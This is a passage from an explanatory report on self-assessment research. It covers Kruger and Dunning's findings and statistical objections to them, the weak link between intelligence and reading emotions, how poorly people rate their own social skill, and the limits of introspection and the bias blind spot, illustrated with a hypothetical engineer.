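The argument doesn't apply equally to every skill. A basketball player doesn't need to be good at free throws to see that one missed. But someone who misreads a colleague's face may need to be better at reading faces to notice the mistake. Sheldon, Dunning and Ames have reported the same pattern for emotional intelligence.

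Kruger and Dunning's claim is about the gap between how well people think they performed and how well they did. This gap can be widest among the least competent people even if they give the lowest estimates, so the claim differs from the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent are the most confident. In *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, the lowest quarter overestimated themselves by 37 percentile points on average, and the highest quarter underestimated themselves by 20. Since the average members of these quarters stand at about the 12th and 88th percentiles, their guesses must have been somewhere near the 50th and 68th, so the better performers still rated themselves higher.

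### Regression toward the mean

The main objection to Kruger and Dunning is that this pattern would appear even if everyone had the same insight. Magnus and Peresetsky trace the objection to a 2002 paper by Krueger and Mueller (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original study). It can be shown with a simple rule that turns everyone's score into a self-estimate, with both measured in standard deviations from the average:

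Self-estimate = 0.3 × score + 0.6

Real people would scatter around this line, and the example assumes the scatter is equally wide at every level of ability. If self-estimates vary as much as scores do, the 0.3 is the correlation between the two. The 0.6 represents people's general tendency to think they are better than average.

A person at the 10th percentile scores 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Her self-estimate is 0.3 × (−1.28) + 0.6 = 0.22, or the 59th percentile. For a person at the 90th percentile, the rule gives 0.3 × 1.28 + 0.6 = 0.98, or the 84th percentile.

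| Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 59th | +49 |
| 50th | 73rd | +23 |
| 90th | 84th | −6 |

The result looks like Kruger and Dunning's, with a large overestimate at the bottom and a small underestimate at the top. Yet everyone in the example has equal insight, because the same rule applies to all of them. Without the added 0.6, the errors would be +25 at the 10th percentile and −25 at the 90th. This general inflation makes the error larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

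Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Self-estimates and scores correlate imperfectly for several reasons. One is that people rely partly on a general view of themselves, like the two students who each chose an estimate halfway between their usual mark and their impression of the exam.

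Luck is another reason for this pattern. Suppose two equally good students both expect to score 60. One gets questions on the topics she revised least and scores 50, while the other is lucky and scores 70. A researcher who groups students by score will put the unlucky one in a lower group, where she looks overconfident, and the lucky one in a higher group, where she looks underconfident. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) point out in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* that such measurement error can produce the pattern even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

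Magnus and Peresetsky propose that the limits of the grading scale alone are enough to explain the Dunning-Kruger effect. A student heading for 97 out of 100 can overestimate their grade by at most three points but can underestimate it by far more, and the opposite holds near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their statistics grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus point for a prediction within three points of the actual grade. The students were quite accurate as a group, predicting 38.6 on average and scoring 39.8. The researchers fitted a model in which each prediction is the actual grade plus random error, kept within the limits of the scale, and concluded that the effect is a statistical artefact.

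Magnus and Peresetsky's own estimates make it hard to accept the scale's limits as a full explanation. The standard fitting method put the typical random error at about 13 points. An average student with a grade of 40 is about three times that far from zero, so the lower limit would hardly ever affect her prediction. To match the students' predictions closely across the whole range, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the typical error to about 30 points. The limits probably matter for students near the top or bottom of a scale, but regression toward the mean doesn't depend on them.

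### Separating skill from luck

Dunning first answers the regression objection with studies that measure skill separately from the test people are judging. Feld and colleagues asked economics students to estimate their result on an exam, but grouped them by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck on the exam couldn't move a student into a weaker group. Dunning reports that the effect shrank somewhat but largely remained. He adds that it also remained when he and his colleagues adjusted their own data for the unreliability of the tests.

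These results show that bad luck on the test doesn't fully explain why weak students overestimate how well they will do. But the results don't establish that weak students have less insight. If students base their estimates partly on a general belief that they are good at economics, the weaker ones will overestimate themselves even when a researcher measures their skill perfectly.

Dunning also argues that the misjudgements are real whatever produces them. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in obstetrics and gynaecology. Those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. A hospital deciding how closely to supervise new doctors should consider these misjudgements even if regression to the mean explains all of them. But we can't infer from them that the weaker students are unusually blind to their own failings,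 because a weak link between estimates and results would produce the same gap.

### Looking for a difference in insight

If the least able people really have less insight, the straight line in the example should not fit. Their self-estimates should either depend less on their actual ability, making the line flatter at the bottom than at the top, or scatter more widely around the line. Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed testing for both in 2020. In their own data on general intelligence, the usual comparison of quarters showed a Dunning-Kruger effect, but the line was essentially straight and the scatter about equal throughout. Hofer and colleagues found an effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence when they compared quarters, but the newer tests gave some support only for verbal intelligence.

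Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied the test for a bend in the line to much better data. They used a study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1970, and combined the results of 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability for each of 4,429 people. Averaging so many tests removes much of the luck. For self-ratings they used seven questions from ages 10 and 16, such as whether the children thought they were clever or good at mathematics. The correlation was 0.50, well above the usual 0.3, and the line did bend:

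Self-rating = −0.119 + 0.553 × ability + 0.119 × ability²

Ability and self-rating are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The slope of this curve is 0.553 + 0.238 × ability. At the 10th percentile of ability the slope is about 0.25, so self-ratings rise by only a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability. At the 90th percentile it is about 0.86. Self-ratings therefore follow ability much more closely among people of high ability, as Kruger and Dunning would expect.

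It is less clear how much the bend matters. The curve accounts for 27.6% of the variation in self-ratings and a straight line for 25.0%, so most of people's errors about themselves are unrelated to the bend. The questions were also coarse. Children could answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether they were good at mathematics, so their answers barely separate the weak from the very weak. When Adamecz and colleagues left out the top and bottom tenths of the ability range, the bend among men became smaller and no longer differed reliably from zero, but it did not shrink among women. Both measures were scaled to average zero, so the study can't measure how much anyone overestimated themselves in absolute terms.

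Women rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than men of the same ability. Self-ratings rose with ability at a similar rate for both sexes, and women were no worse than men at judging how able they were relative to others of their own sex.

The dual-burden account is about whether people notice their mistakes, so confidence in single answers tests it more directly. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Skill and self-knowledge*, a Registered Report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer. Poor performers' confidence ratings distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers. But metacognitive efficiency, which measures this ability after adjusting for how well people do the task, was unrelated to performance. Poor performers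 were also less confident overall than good ones, as they should be. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the dual-burden account is wrong.

Dunning relies on a study that seems to show the opposite. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated two of the original experiments, on logic and grammar, with more than 3,500 people in each. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In one, everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer is right, and estimates go wrong because people also draw on prior beliefs about their ability. In the other, poor performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. The second model predicted people's estimates better.

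The two findings are compatible. Someone who understands little of a logic problem has little evidence to use in answering it, and equally little for judging her answer afterwards. So Kruger and Dunning are right that a person who lacks a skill is less able to spot her own mistakes, and McIntosh and colleagues are right that she has no further defect in self-knowledge. The missing evidence is what matters when people decide which of their answers to trust, so it seems too strong to say that Kruger and Dunning's account is refuted.

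### Sorting people by what they expected

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, claim that the effect runs the other way, with overconfidence highest among the able. They base this on a theory of why overconfidence exists. They compare it to a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can drag around and survive. An expert driver who overrates himself will probably get home safely, whereas a novice with the same belief may crash. Because high self-belief is less harmful to able people, others can reasonably take it as a sign of ability. Everyone then has a reason to believe a little more in themselves than the facts support. In the theory, people's dislike of losses keeps this overconfidence from ruining them, because it makes them act more cautiously than they talk.

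The evidence comes from a new analysis of a large replication of the original experiments. In a companion article, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), Dawson and de Meza explain that they grouped people by the score they expected instead of the score they got. Bad luck on a test can't affect the score a person expects if they don't know about it. They found that people who expected high scores did better on the test and also overestimated themselves more.

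Grouping people by expectation, however, creates its own regression problem. In the invented data above, people whose self-estimates are in the top tenth place themselves at about the 97th percentile, but their average score is only at the 65th. People whose self-estimates are in the lowest tenth or so place themselves at about the 25th percentile and score at about the 35th. The most confident people now look the most overconfident, although the same rule earlier made the worst performers look that way.

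Dawson and de Meza recognise that chance affects people's expectations as well as their scores, and say their final method treats randomness in both equally. This is better than sorting people by either measure alone. But such a correction depends on how much of the variation in each measure the analyst attributes to chance, so different assumptions could change the result. In their article for general readers, they don't say how much more overconfident the able were. The University of Bath's press release for the paper, *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, presents the result as a reversal, but also says that poor performers may sometimes be unable to recognise their own incompetence.

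The British data only partly fit the new claim. If the line bends upward, people at both the top and the bottom of the ability range rate themselves higher than a straight line would predict. Adamecz and colleagues found this among men in the top fifth of ability, but not among women in the top fifth. Present evidence better supports the claim that able people can be overconfident than the claim that they are the most overconfident.

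### When a mistaken belief produces confidence

The best remaining evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation comes from people who are systematically wrong. Dunning describes a study with Williams and Kruger in which participants answered financial questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One question asked what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The answer is £265, because each year's interest also earns interest. Some people added £5 a year and got £200. They were quite confident, since they had a rule and had applied it correctly. People who had no rule were more likely to realise that they didn't know.

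Regression toward the mean does not explain this difference, because it depends only on people's scores, not on how they arrived at their wrong answers. The study also refines the dual-burden argument, because it suggests that people who merely lack knowledge are often properly unsure. A false belief harms self-assessment more, because it gives people both an answer and a reason to trust it.

Dunning cites a survey of 1,300 Americans that may show the same thing. About a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists did, and this group knew the least. Regression to the mean can weaken a positive link between claimed and actual knowledge, but it can't make the link negative. Vaccines are contentious, though, and some respondents may have been expressing distrust of doctors more than judging their own knowledge.

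His example from medical training is harder to interpret. Of 95 students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of them recognised that they had failed before they saw a video of their performance. Most of the students who failed clearly had a serious blind spot. To tell whether they had less insight than the students who passed, we would need to know what the passing students believed about their own performance and why. If almost everyone in the class expected to pass, the 59 who did could have been right about themselves without knowing any more about their own technique than those who failed.

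The engineer could be overconfident about people for the same reason as the investor who expects £200. She believes that anyone would rather hear about a fault now than have the design fail later, so she goes into every meeting with a clear prediction and doesn't feel that she is guessing. A new colleague with no theory about the team might predict their reactions just as badly, but he would be more likely to ask someone first.

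## High intelligence with weak social and emotional prediction

Tests of abstract thinking and of understanding others correlate positively, but so weakly that many very intelligent people read others badly. The engineer, who is strong on circuits and weak on people, fits the stereotype that a gift for abstract thinking makes someone worse at understanding others. If that trade-off were real, the correlation would be negative.

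### How common the combination is

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) combined 471 results from 133 samples. The emotion tests asked people to recognise emotions from nonverbal cues such as the face, voice or body. Scores correlated with intelligence at 0.19 on average. The correlation was similar for reasoning, acquired knowledge, spatial ability, memory and mental speed, but measures of academic achievement, such as SAT scores, showed no link with emotion recognition.

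An earlier meta-analysis, *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014), covered one popular test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes. People see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose which of four words best describes the person's state of mind. The test's designers believed that it was independent of general intelligence. The meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.24 between test scores and intelligence across 77 results from 3,583 people, and verbal and non-verbal intelligence contributed equally. Single results ranged from −0.34 to 0.80, though both extremes came from samples of 20 people or fewer.

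An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. If both abilities follow bell curves and the relationship is a straight line, a correlation of 0.19 puts the expected emotion-reading score of someone with that IQ at:

0.19 × 2 = 0.38 standard deviations above average

That is about the 65th percentile. Individual scores vary around this point with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.19²), or 0.98. Of 100 people with the engineer's IQ, about 35 would therefore be below the population average at reading emotions, compared with 50 in the general population. About eight would be more than one standard deviation below average, compared with 16. High intelligence makes the weakness less likely, but the combination is still not unusual.

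The result depends on the correlation. Baker and colleagues found 0.15 in studies that used the Wechsler scales, a standard family of IQ tests, and 0.32 in studies that used other tests. Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues report a much stronger association, 0.55, in *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*. Heck, Brown and Chabris (2024) found 0.61 between the combined score on three social tests and the score on nine IQ questions in *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*.

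| Source | Correlation | Expected position at IQ 130, in standard deviations | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, Wechsler scales | 0.15 | +0.30 | 38% |
| Schlegel and colleagues | 0.19 | +0.38 | 35% |
| Baker and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | +0.48 | 31% |
| Baker and colleagues, other tests | 0.32 | +0.64 | 25% |
| Connolly and colleagues | 0.55 | +1.10 | 9% |
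| Heck and colleagues, first study | 0.61 | +1.22 | 6% |

Unreliable tests weaken a correlation, and Baker and colleagues suspect that their figure is too low for this reason. But unreliability explains only a small part of the difference between the estimates. If an emotion test has a reliability of 0.65 and an IQ test 0.90, the 0.19 rises to 0.19 / √(0.65 × 0.90), or about 0.25, and the chance of being below average falls only to 30%. The 0.61 may also be too high. Heck and colleagues' participants took all the tests online in one sitting, and anyone who hurried would have done badly on everything, which makes separate abilities look more closely related. The researchers removed 28 people who failed attention checks, but such checks rarely catch everyone. The estimate by Schlegel and colleagues is the safest to use because it draws on 133 samples.

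The stereotype may survive because people meet each other through work. Baker and colleagues cite research in which humanities students outscored physical science students on the eyes test. In another study, people who chose careers in law or the visual arts scored above average, and those in computing did not. Such differences can exist between fields even though more intelligent people tend to be better at reading emotions in the population as a whole. Hiring could exaggerate them. If a firm forgives poor social skills only in brilliant applicants, its most brilliant employees will be the least tactful.

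Most of these tests concern emotions that people are already showing, whereas the engineer has to predict a reaction before it happens. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding is closer to her problem. In one question, Eve's irritating neighbour moves away, and test-takers choose whether she is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.5 between this test and vocabulary, so intelligent people probably do rather well on it. But the question supplies the relevant facts and prompts the reader to think about feelings. In a meeting about overheating, the engineer has to notice for herself that feelings matter, so she could score well on the test and still offend her colleague.

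### Whether people know how well they read others

Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants to compare people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy (the ability to work out what others think and feel) with their scores on tests of it. The ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in test scores, a correlation of about 0.1. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher test score about 53% of the time. Ratings of affective empathy (sharing other people's feelings) predicted test scores about as well as ratings of cognitive empathy did. The relationship was no stronger in adults than in children.

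This may be partly because of what the questionnaires ask. Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (2022) that many ask whether people tend to take another person's perspective, not whether they get it right. The engineer could truthfully say that she tries to see her colleague's side, and still misjudge him by assuming he would be grateful because she would be. In three studies with 2,376 people in total, Sunahara and colleagues found little connection between the tendency to take another person's perspective and performance on social tests. How easily people recognised their own emotions predicted performance better.

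More direct questions do not seem to help much. Hendel and Brysbaert asked 227 adults whether they found it hard to recognise particular emotions, such as anger, in someone's eyes or face. The answers were unrelated to scores on four emotion tests. *Beyond emotional intelligence* (D'Amico and Geraci, 2023) describes a test taken by 1,084 Italians aged 10 to 19. Participants' general view of their emotional abilities correlated with their performance at 0.04. Even their ratings of how well they had done, given immediately after each of the eight tasks, correlated with performance at only 0.09. Katyal and Fleming's review found that confidence in single judgments of emotion does predict accuracy, so people may have some useful information while judging a face that they don't use when rating their performance on the whole task.

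In Heck and colleagues' first study, 505 Americans took the eyes test, a short version of the situational test, and a test with animated shapes whose movements suggest intentions. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they had better social skills than the average person. Those who agreed more strongly tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.26. Only 37% of those who claimed to be above average beat the median score. Average agreement was 3.3 in the lowest-scoring quarter and 2.5 in the highest-scoring quarter.

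Heck and colleagues found the negative correlation for social skills again in their preregistered second study. Regression toward the mean can't explain a negative correlation. Careless participants might, if they did badly on the tests and agreed with every statement, but the same carelessness should have affected claims about intelligence, and the researchers found no such reversal there. A likelier explanation is that people use "social skills" to mean different things. Someone who chats easily with strangers may agree with the statement about social skills without having thought about how accurately she reads people.

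The first study also allows a rough prediction for someone like the engineer. Participants with higher IQ scores rated their social skills lower, with a correlation of −0.19. Combining this with the other two correlations gives the following equation, with everything in standard deviations from the average:

Self-rated social skill = −0.23 × social test score − 0.05 × IQ score

For a person two standard deviations above average on the IQ questions and one below average on the social tests, it gives 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13, so she would rate her social skills very slightly above average. Neither her intelligence nor her social weakness would have much effect on her self-rating.

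### Reactions to feedback about social skill

A person with this kind of blind spot might still correct her view of her own abilities if someone showed her a test result. Sheldon, Dunning and Ames examined this in three studies of students in professional degree programmes, reported in *Emotionally Unskilled, Unaware, and Uninterested in Learning More* (2014). These programmes select for academic ability, so most of the students were probably above average in intelligence.

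The students took the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which covers perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, and using them in thinking. The lowest scorers were the least aware of how they had done, although regression toward the mean could explain part of that.

The researchers then gave the students their results. Low scorers were more inclined than high scorers to doubt the test's accuracy or to say that emotional intelligence had little relevance for them. They disputed whichever was easier to dispute. When the researchers offered to sell them a book on emotional intelligence, top scorers were more likely than bottom scorers to buy it. Low scorers were also less willing to pay for coaching.

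Some of this doubt is reasonable. A student who believes she is well above average should find a result near the bottom harder to accept than one near the top, because it conflicts more with her other beliefs about herself. Her lack of interest in the book is harder to justify, because even if she thinks the test has only an even chance of being right, she has more to gain from improving than a top scorer does. But she may simply find the subject dull. People who are interested in emotions probably buy more books about them and learn more about them, so the difference in sales may not be a reaction to the feedback.

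### Why the weakness can stay hidden

Researchers have measured the mismatch between self-ratings and test scores and recorded what people do after a bad result. Explanations for why everyday life doesn't correct the mismatch are largely conjecture.

Heck and colleagues suggest that people learn something about their verbal and numerical ability from exam results, but rarely get valid feedback on their social skills and even more rarely learn how they compare with others. D'Amico and Geraci make the same argument about emotions. They add that emotional problems have uncertain solutions, so people often can't tell whether they made the best choice. These claims don't come from experiments that varied the feedback people received.

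If the engineer misjudges a circuit, it overheats on the test bench that afternoon, and the thermometer reading doesn't depend on whether anyone likes her. If she misjudges her colleague, he may thank her for the comment because other people are watching, and start to avoid her only the next day, when she is thinking about something else. His avoidance is also ambiguous, because he could be busy, ill or worried about a deadline. Politeness, delay and ambiguity would each make it harder for her to connect his behaviour with what she said.

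Her intelligence might make this worse. She finds causes for a living, so she can say that one colleague avoids her because he is under pressure, and that another stopped asking for her advice because he changed projects. Either explanation may be correct. But if she finds a separate reason for every failure, she never has to consider that the failures might have a common cause.

If this plausible story is right, then among people with equally poor social scores, the more intelligent ones should rate their social skills higher, because they are better at explaining their failures away. In the equation above, however, a higher IQ score went with a very slightly lower self-rating at any given social score. The idea could still be right, since nine questions are a crude measure of intelligence and a single rating of social skill doesn't show how someone explained a particular incident, but it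 has no direct support at present.

### Autistic people with strong reasoning and weak emotion reading

Autism is a lifelong condition that often involves difficulty with social communication, and many autistic people have average or high intelligence. Some of them have a more pronounced profile like the engineer's. This profile is too common in the general population to be a sign of autism by itself, but research on autistic people shows that someone can have it and be well aware of it.

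In *Discrepancy between high non-verbal intelligence and low accuracy at reading emotional expressions* (2022), Hadjikhani, Galazka and colleagues tested 33 autistic people and 74 others aged between 14 and 41. Everyone took the eyes test and Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns. They also filled in the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire about their own empathy and social skills. The researchers put both test scores on a common scale and subtracted the eyes score from the matrices score, so a high number meant that a person's reasoning was much stronger than their emotion reading.

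The two groups didn't differ reliably in the average size of this gap. But the gap accounted for 44% of the variation in self-reported empathy in the autistic group, compared with 0.6% in the other group. For each additional point of gap, autistic participants scored about 3.5 points lower on the questionnaire, where their average was 24.5. The 44% comes from only 33 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 67%.

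These participants had what this report calls a known weakness. Those whose emotion reading lagged furthest behind their reasoning also described the most social difficulty. The eyes score alone correlated with self-reported empathy at 0.38 in the autistic group and 0.07 in the other group. The higher correlation may reflect better insight among the autistic participants, but their eyes scores also varied more, which tends to raise a correlation.

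In the autistic group, Hadjikhani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between matrices scores and self-reported empathy, but it must be negative to be consistent with their other published numbers. The autistic participants who reasoned better therefore tended to report more social difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mainly helped people explain their failures away. They may have noticed their difficulties more accurately. Hadjikhani and colleagues also suggest a comparison with dyslexia, which seems to be especially disabling for very able people because they and others expect more of them. An able autistic person might likewise report more difficulty than someone else with the same problems. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no outside record of how the participants got on with people.

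### Doubts about the tests

All of this research depends on tests that treat some readings of an emotion as right and others as wrong. Researchers can't measure feelings directly, as an engineer can measure a circuit's temperature. In the case of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, the test's designers concluded that even experts couldn't be certain of the right answers, so they used consensus scoring, which gives the most credit to the most common answer.

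Suppose 60% of people say a man's face in a photograph shows annoyance and 30% say disappointment. Answering "annoyance" then earns twice as much credit as answering "disappointment", even if the man was disappointed. A perceptive person could lose points for seeing what most people miss. Scores also depend on whose consensus is used. D'Amico and Geraci's test, which uses the same method, has one answer key from the 1,084 young people and another from 40 scholars of emotion. Total scores under the two keys correlate at 0.64. With that correlation, two randomly chosen people would rank in opposite orders under the two keys roughly 28% of the time.

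The low scorers in Sheldon, Dunning and Ames's research therefore had reason to question the test, but the high scorers had just as much reason and questioned it less.

Some newer tests avoid consensus scoring. In the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, for instance, actors perform emotions in short video clips, and the right answer is the emotion the actor was asked to show. Each clip therefore has a definite answer, but people may express acted emotions differently from real ones.

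Damian Milton argues that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. If so, a test in which autistic people interpret non-autistic faces measures only one side of the problem. The same could be true of the engineer and her colleague. She didn't foresee that he would feel humiliated, but he, who hasn't been tested, also failed to see that she was trying to help him.

Hendel and Brysbaert raise a more general doubt about whether emotion tests predict how people fare socially. They gave 227 participants four emotion tests, two tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and many questionnaires about their social lives. Scores on the emotion tests correlated so closely with vocabulary and general knowledge that several analyses didn't clearly separate the two groups of tests. But they didn't correlate with having more friends, feeling less lonely or preferring jobs that involve people.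 On the Geneva test, better performers tended to be less socially confident, with a correlation of −0.30. Hendel and Brysbaert suggest that test designers have to make the cues faint or brief, since otherwise everyone would get the answers right. Cues in ordinary life are usually plainer, so a talent for reading faint ones may make little difference.

If they are right, the weak link between self-ratings and test scores doesn't prove that people lack insight. Participants may be judging their everyday social functioning fairly well while the tests measure something closer to general cleverness. The estimate for people with an IQ of 130 would also change. Part of the 0.19 correlation would come from the vocabulary and reasoning the tests require, so the share of such people who are below average at reading others in daily life would be closer to half than to 35%.

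Hendel and Brysbaert measured social functioning by asking people about it, which weakens this argument. They reply that it would be odd to doubt people who say they feel lonely. That is a fair point about loneliness, but people can misread others without knowing it, whether they feel lonely or confident in company.

Records of what people do would be more informative, but they are scarce. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study in which McLean and colleagues built an emotion test from police body-camera videos and compared officers' scores with how often they had been involved in incidents of force over 18 months. Officers with higher scores had fewer incidents, but the link was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for officers' shifts and precincts. The researchers also had not measured the officers' intelligence.

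## Why introspection misses some weaknesses

The engineer could look for her weakness by thinking back over the meeting. She would correctly remember that the design was going to overheat, that her colleague stood to gain from knowing it, and that she meant well. Her mistake was that she never considered how criticism feels in front of an audience, and she would miss this when thinking back because she can only remember thoughts she had.

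Introspection means forming a belief about one's own mental state from access to that state rather than from outside evidence. It works for things that pass through awareness, such as the steps of a sum done in the head. But with many mental processes, we are aware only of the result. A person can usually recall her mother's maiden name at once without being able to say how she did it. If such a process distorts a judgment, she may search her thoughts carefully and find only good reasons for the judgment.

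### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

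Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices using a theory about what usually causes such choices. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason to like it than its place on a table. People can therefore explain themselves fluently, and they are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one. If Nisbett and Wilson are correct, people who only read about an experiment should give much the same explanations as those who took part, and in several studies they did.

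The main objection goes back to a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical pairs, this rule always selects the rightmost one. A shopper who follows it is comparing quality, so she is correct to give quality as her reason. Position only determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day, starting on Monday, and takes the one she sees on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

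This is a good objection to the claim that the shoppers didn't know how they had chosen, but it is weaker evidence that they had no blind spot. A shopper who follows the rule favours whatever she sees last, believes it is better even when it is identical to the others, and denies that its position made a difference. She may know her reasons and still be unaware of this weakness.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments avoids the objection, because it doesn't depend on the order in which people looked at things. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him said instead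 that his accent and appearance had made them like him less.

The pairs in the stocking experiment also didn't differ, so people had no good reason for choosing one over another. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices for which people did have reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which varied on nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. On average, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and at 0.57 when the choices were between films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

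Other people saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. Their correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their own reasons than an observer does.

But the conditions favoured introspection. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later gave them the list of attributes to rate. An influence like the order of the stockings would not be on such a list. Participants were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had relied only on the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Some people were almost perfect and others did worse than chance, and questionnaires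 about self-insight did not predict who would do well.

Through introspection, people therefore seem fairly good at recalling the considerations they weighed, but poor at noticing influences they never thought of as considerations. The engineer could probably say how much the heat, the cost and the deadline each mattered when she decided to speak.

### The bias blind spot

A person who finds no sign of a bias in her thoughts may conclude that she doesn't have it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave people short descriptions of biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. People rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. This tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself is called the bias blind spot. It differs from a blind spot in the general sense, which is a weakness missing from someone's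 self-model, because it involves a comparison with others. For example, someone who thinks nobody is biased has missed all her own biases but doesn't show the bias blind spot.

People tend to think they are less biased than others. Pronin and Kugler (2007) attributed this to how people look for bias. People judge others by their behavior, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts and motives for bias. They find none, because these biases are unconscious, and take that as evidence that they are unbiased.

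The less often introspection would reveal a real bias, the weaker the evidence from finding none. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that she turned down a proposal because she dislikes its author, and that introspection never leads her to find a bias that isn't there. If it would reveal a real bias nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower her estimate to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it would reveal one only one time in twenty, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%. On Pronin and Kugler's account, introspection rarely reveals people's biases, but people treat finding nothing as strong evidence that they are unbiased.

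*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in the second of two online experiments, which together covered 18 biases and 1,057 people. Pronin and Kugler's participants had said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Participants in the 2022 experiment said they relied more on how people generally behave in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Those who leaned more towards introspection for themselves than for others had slightly larger bias blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

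That is weak support, but the test itself is doubtful because it asks people to report how they arrived at a judgment, which Nisbett and Wilson say people often can't do. Someone could search her own thoughts for bias, find nothing, and honestly say that she had been thinking about how people behave.

### Whether clever people are more biased

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that more intelligent people had, if anything, larger bias blind spots. They used biases from research on reasoning, such as judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time. People who scored higher on measures of ability and careful thinking had slightly larger blind spots, with correlations between about 0.10 and 0.26 in the first of two studies. People without a bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases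 themselves.

West and colleagues found that more able people were about as biased as everyone else on most of their tasks, and slightly less biased on a few. Earlier research had found that most reasoning biases are weaker in more able people or unrelated to ability, and they had deliberately chosen biases that seemed unrelated to it. *The New Yorker* covered the work under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid", which suggests, contrary to the results, that clever people are more biased.

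Their explanation is that able people usually outperform others on thinking tasks and expected to do so here too. That expectation was sensible, but it was wrong for these biases. The engineer is therefore no more likely than her colleagues to show them, but her record gives her a reason to think she won't.

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire covering 14 biases, most of them social, such as favouring one's own group. On average, people rated themselves less prone than others to every bias, and those who exempted themselves from one tended to exempt themselves from other biases too. This blind spot was unrelated to self-reported verbal scores on college admissions tests, and slightly smaller in people who reported higher mathematics scores. Perhaps clever people don't think intelligence protects them from social biases.

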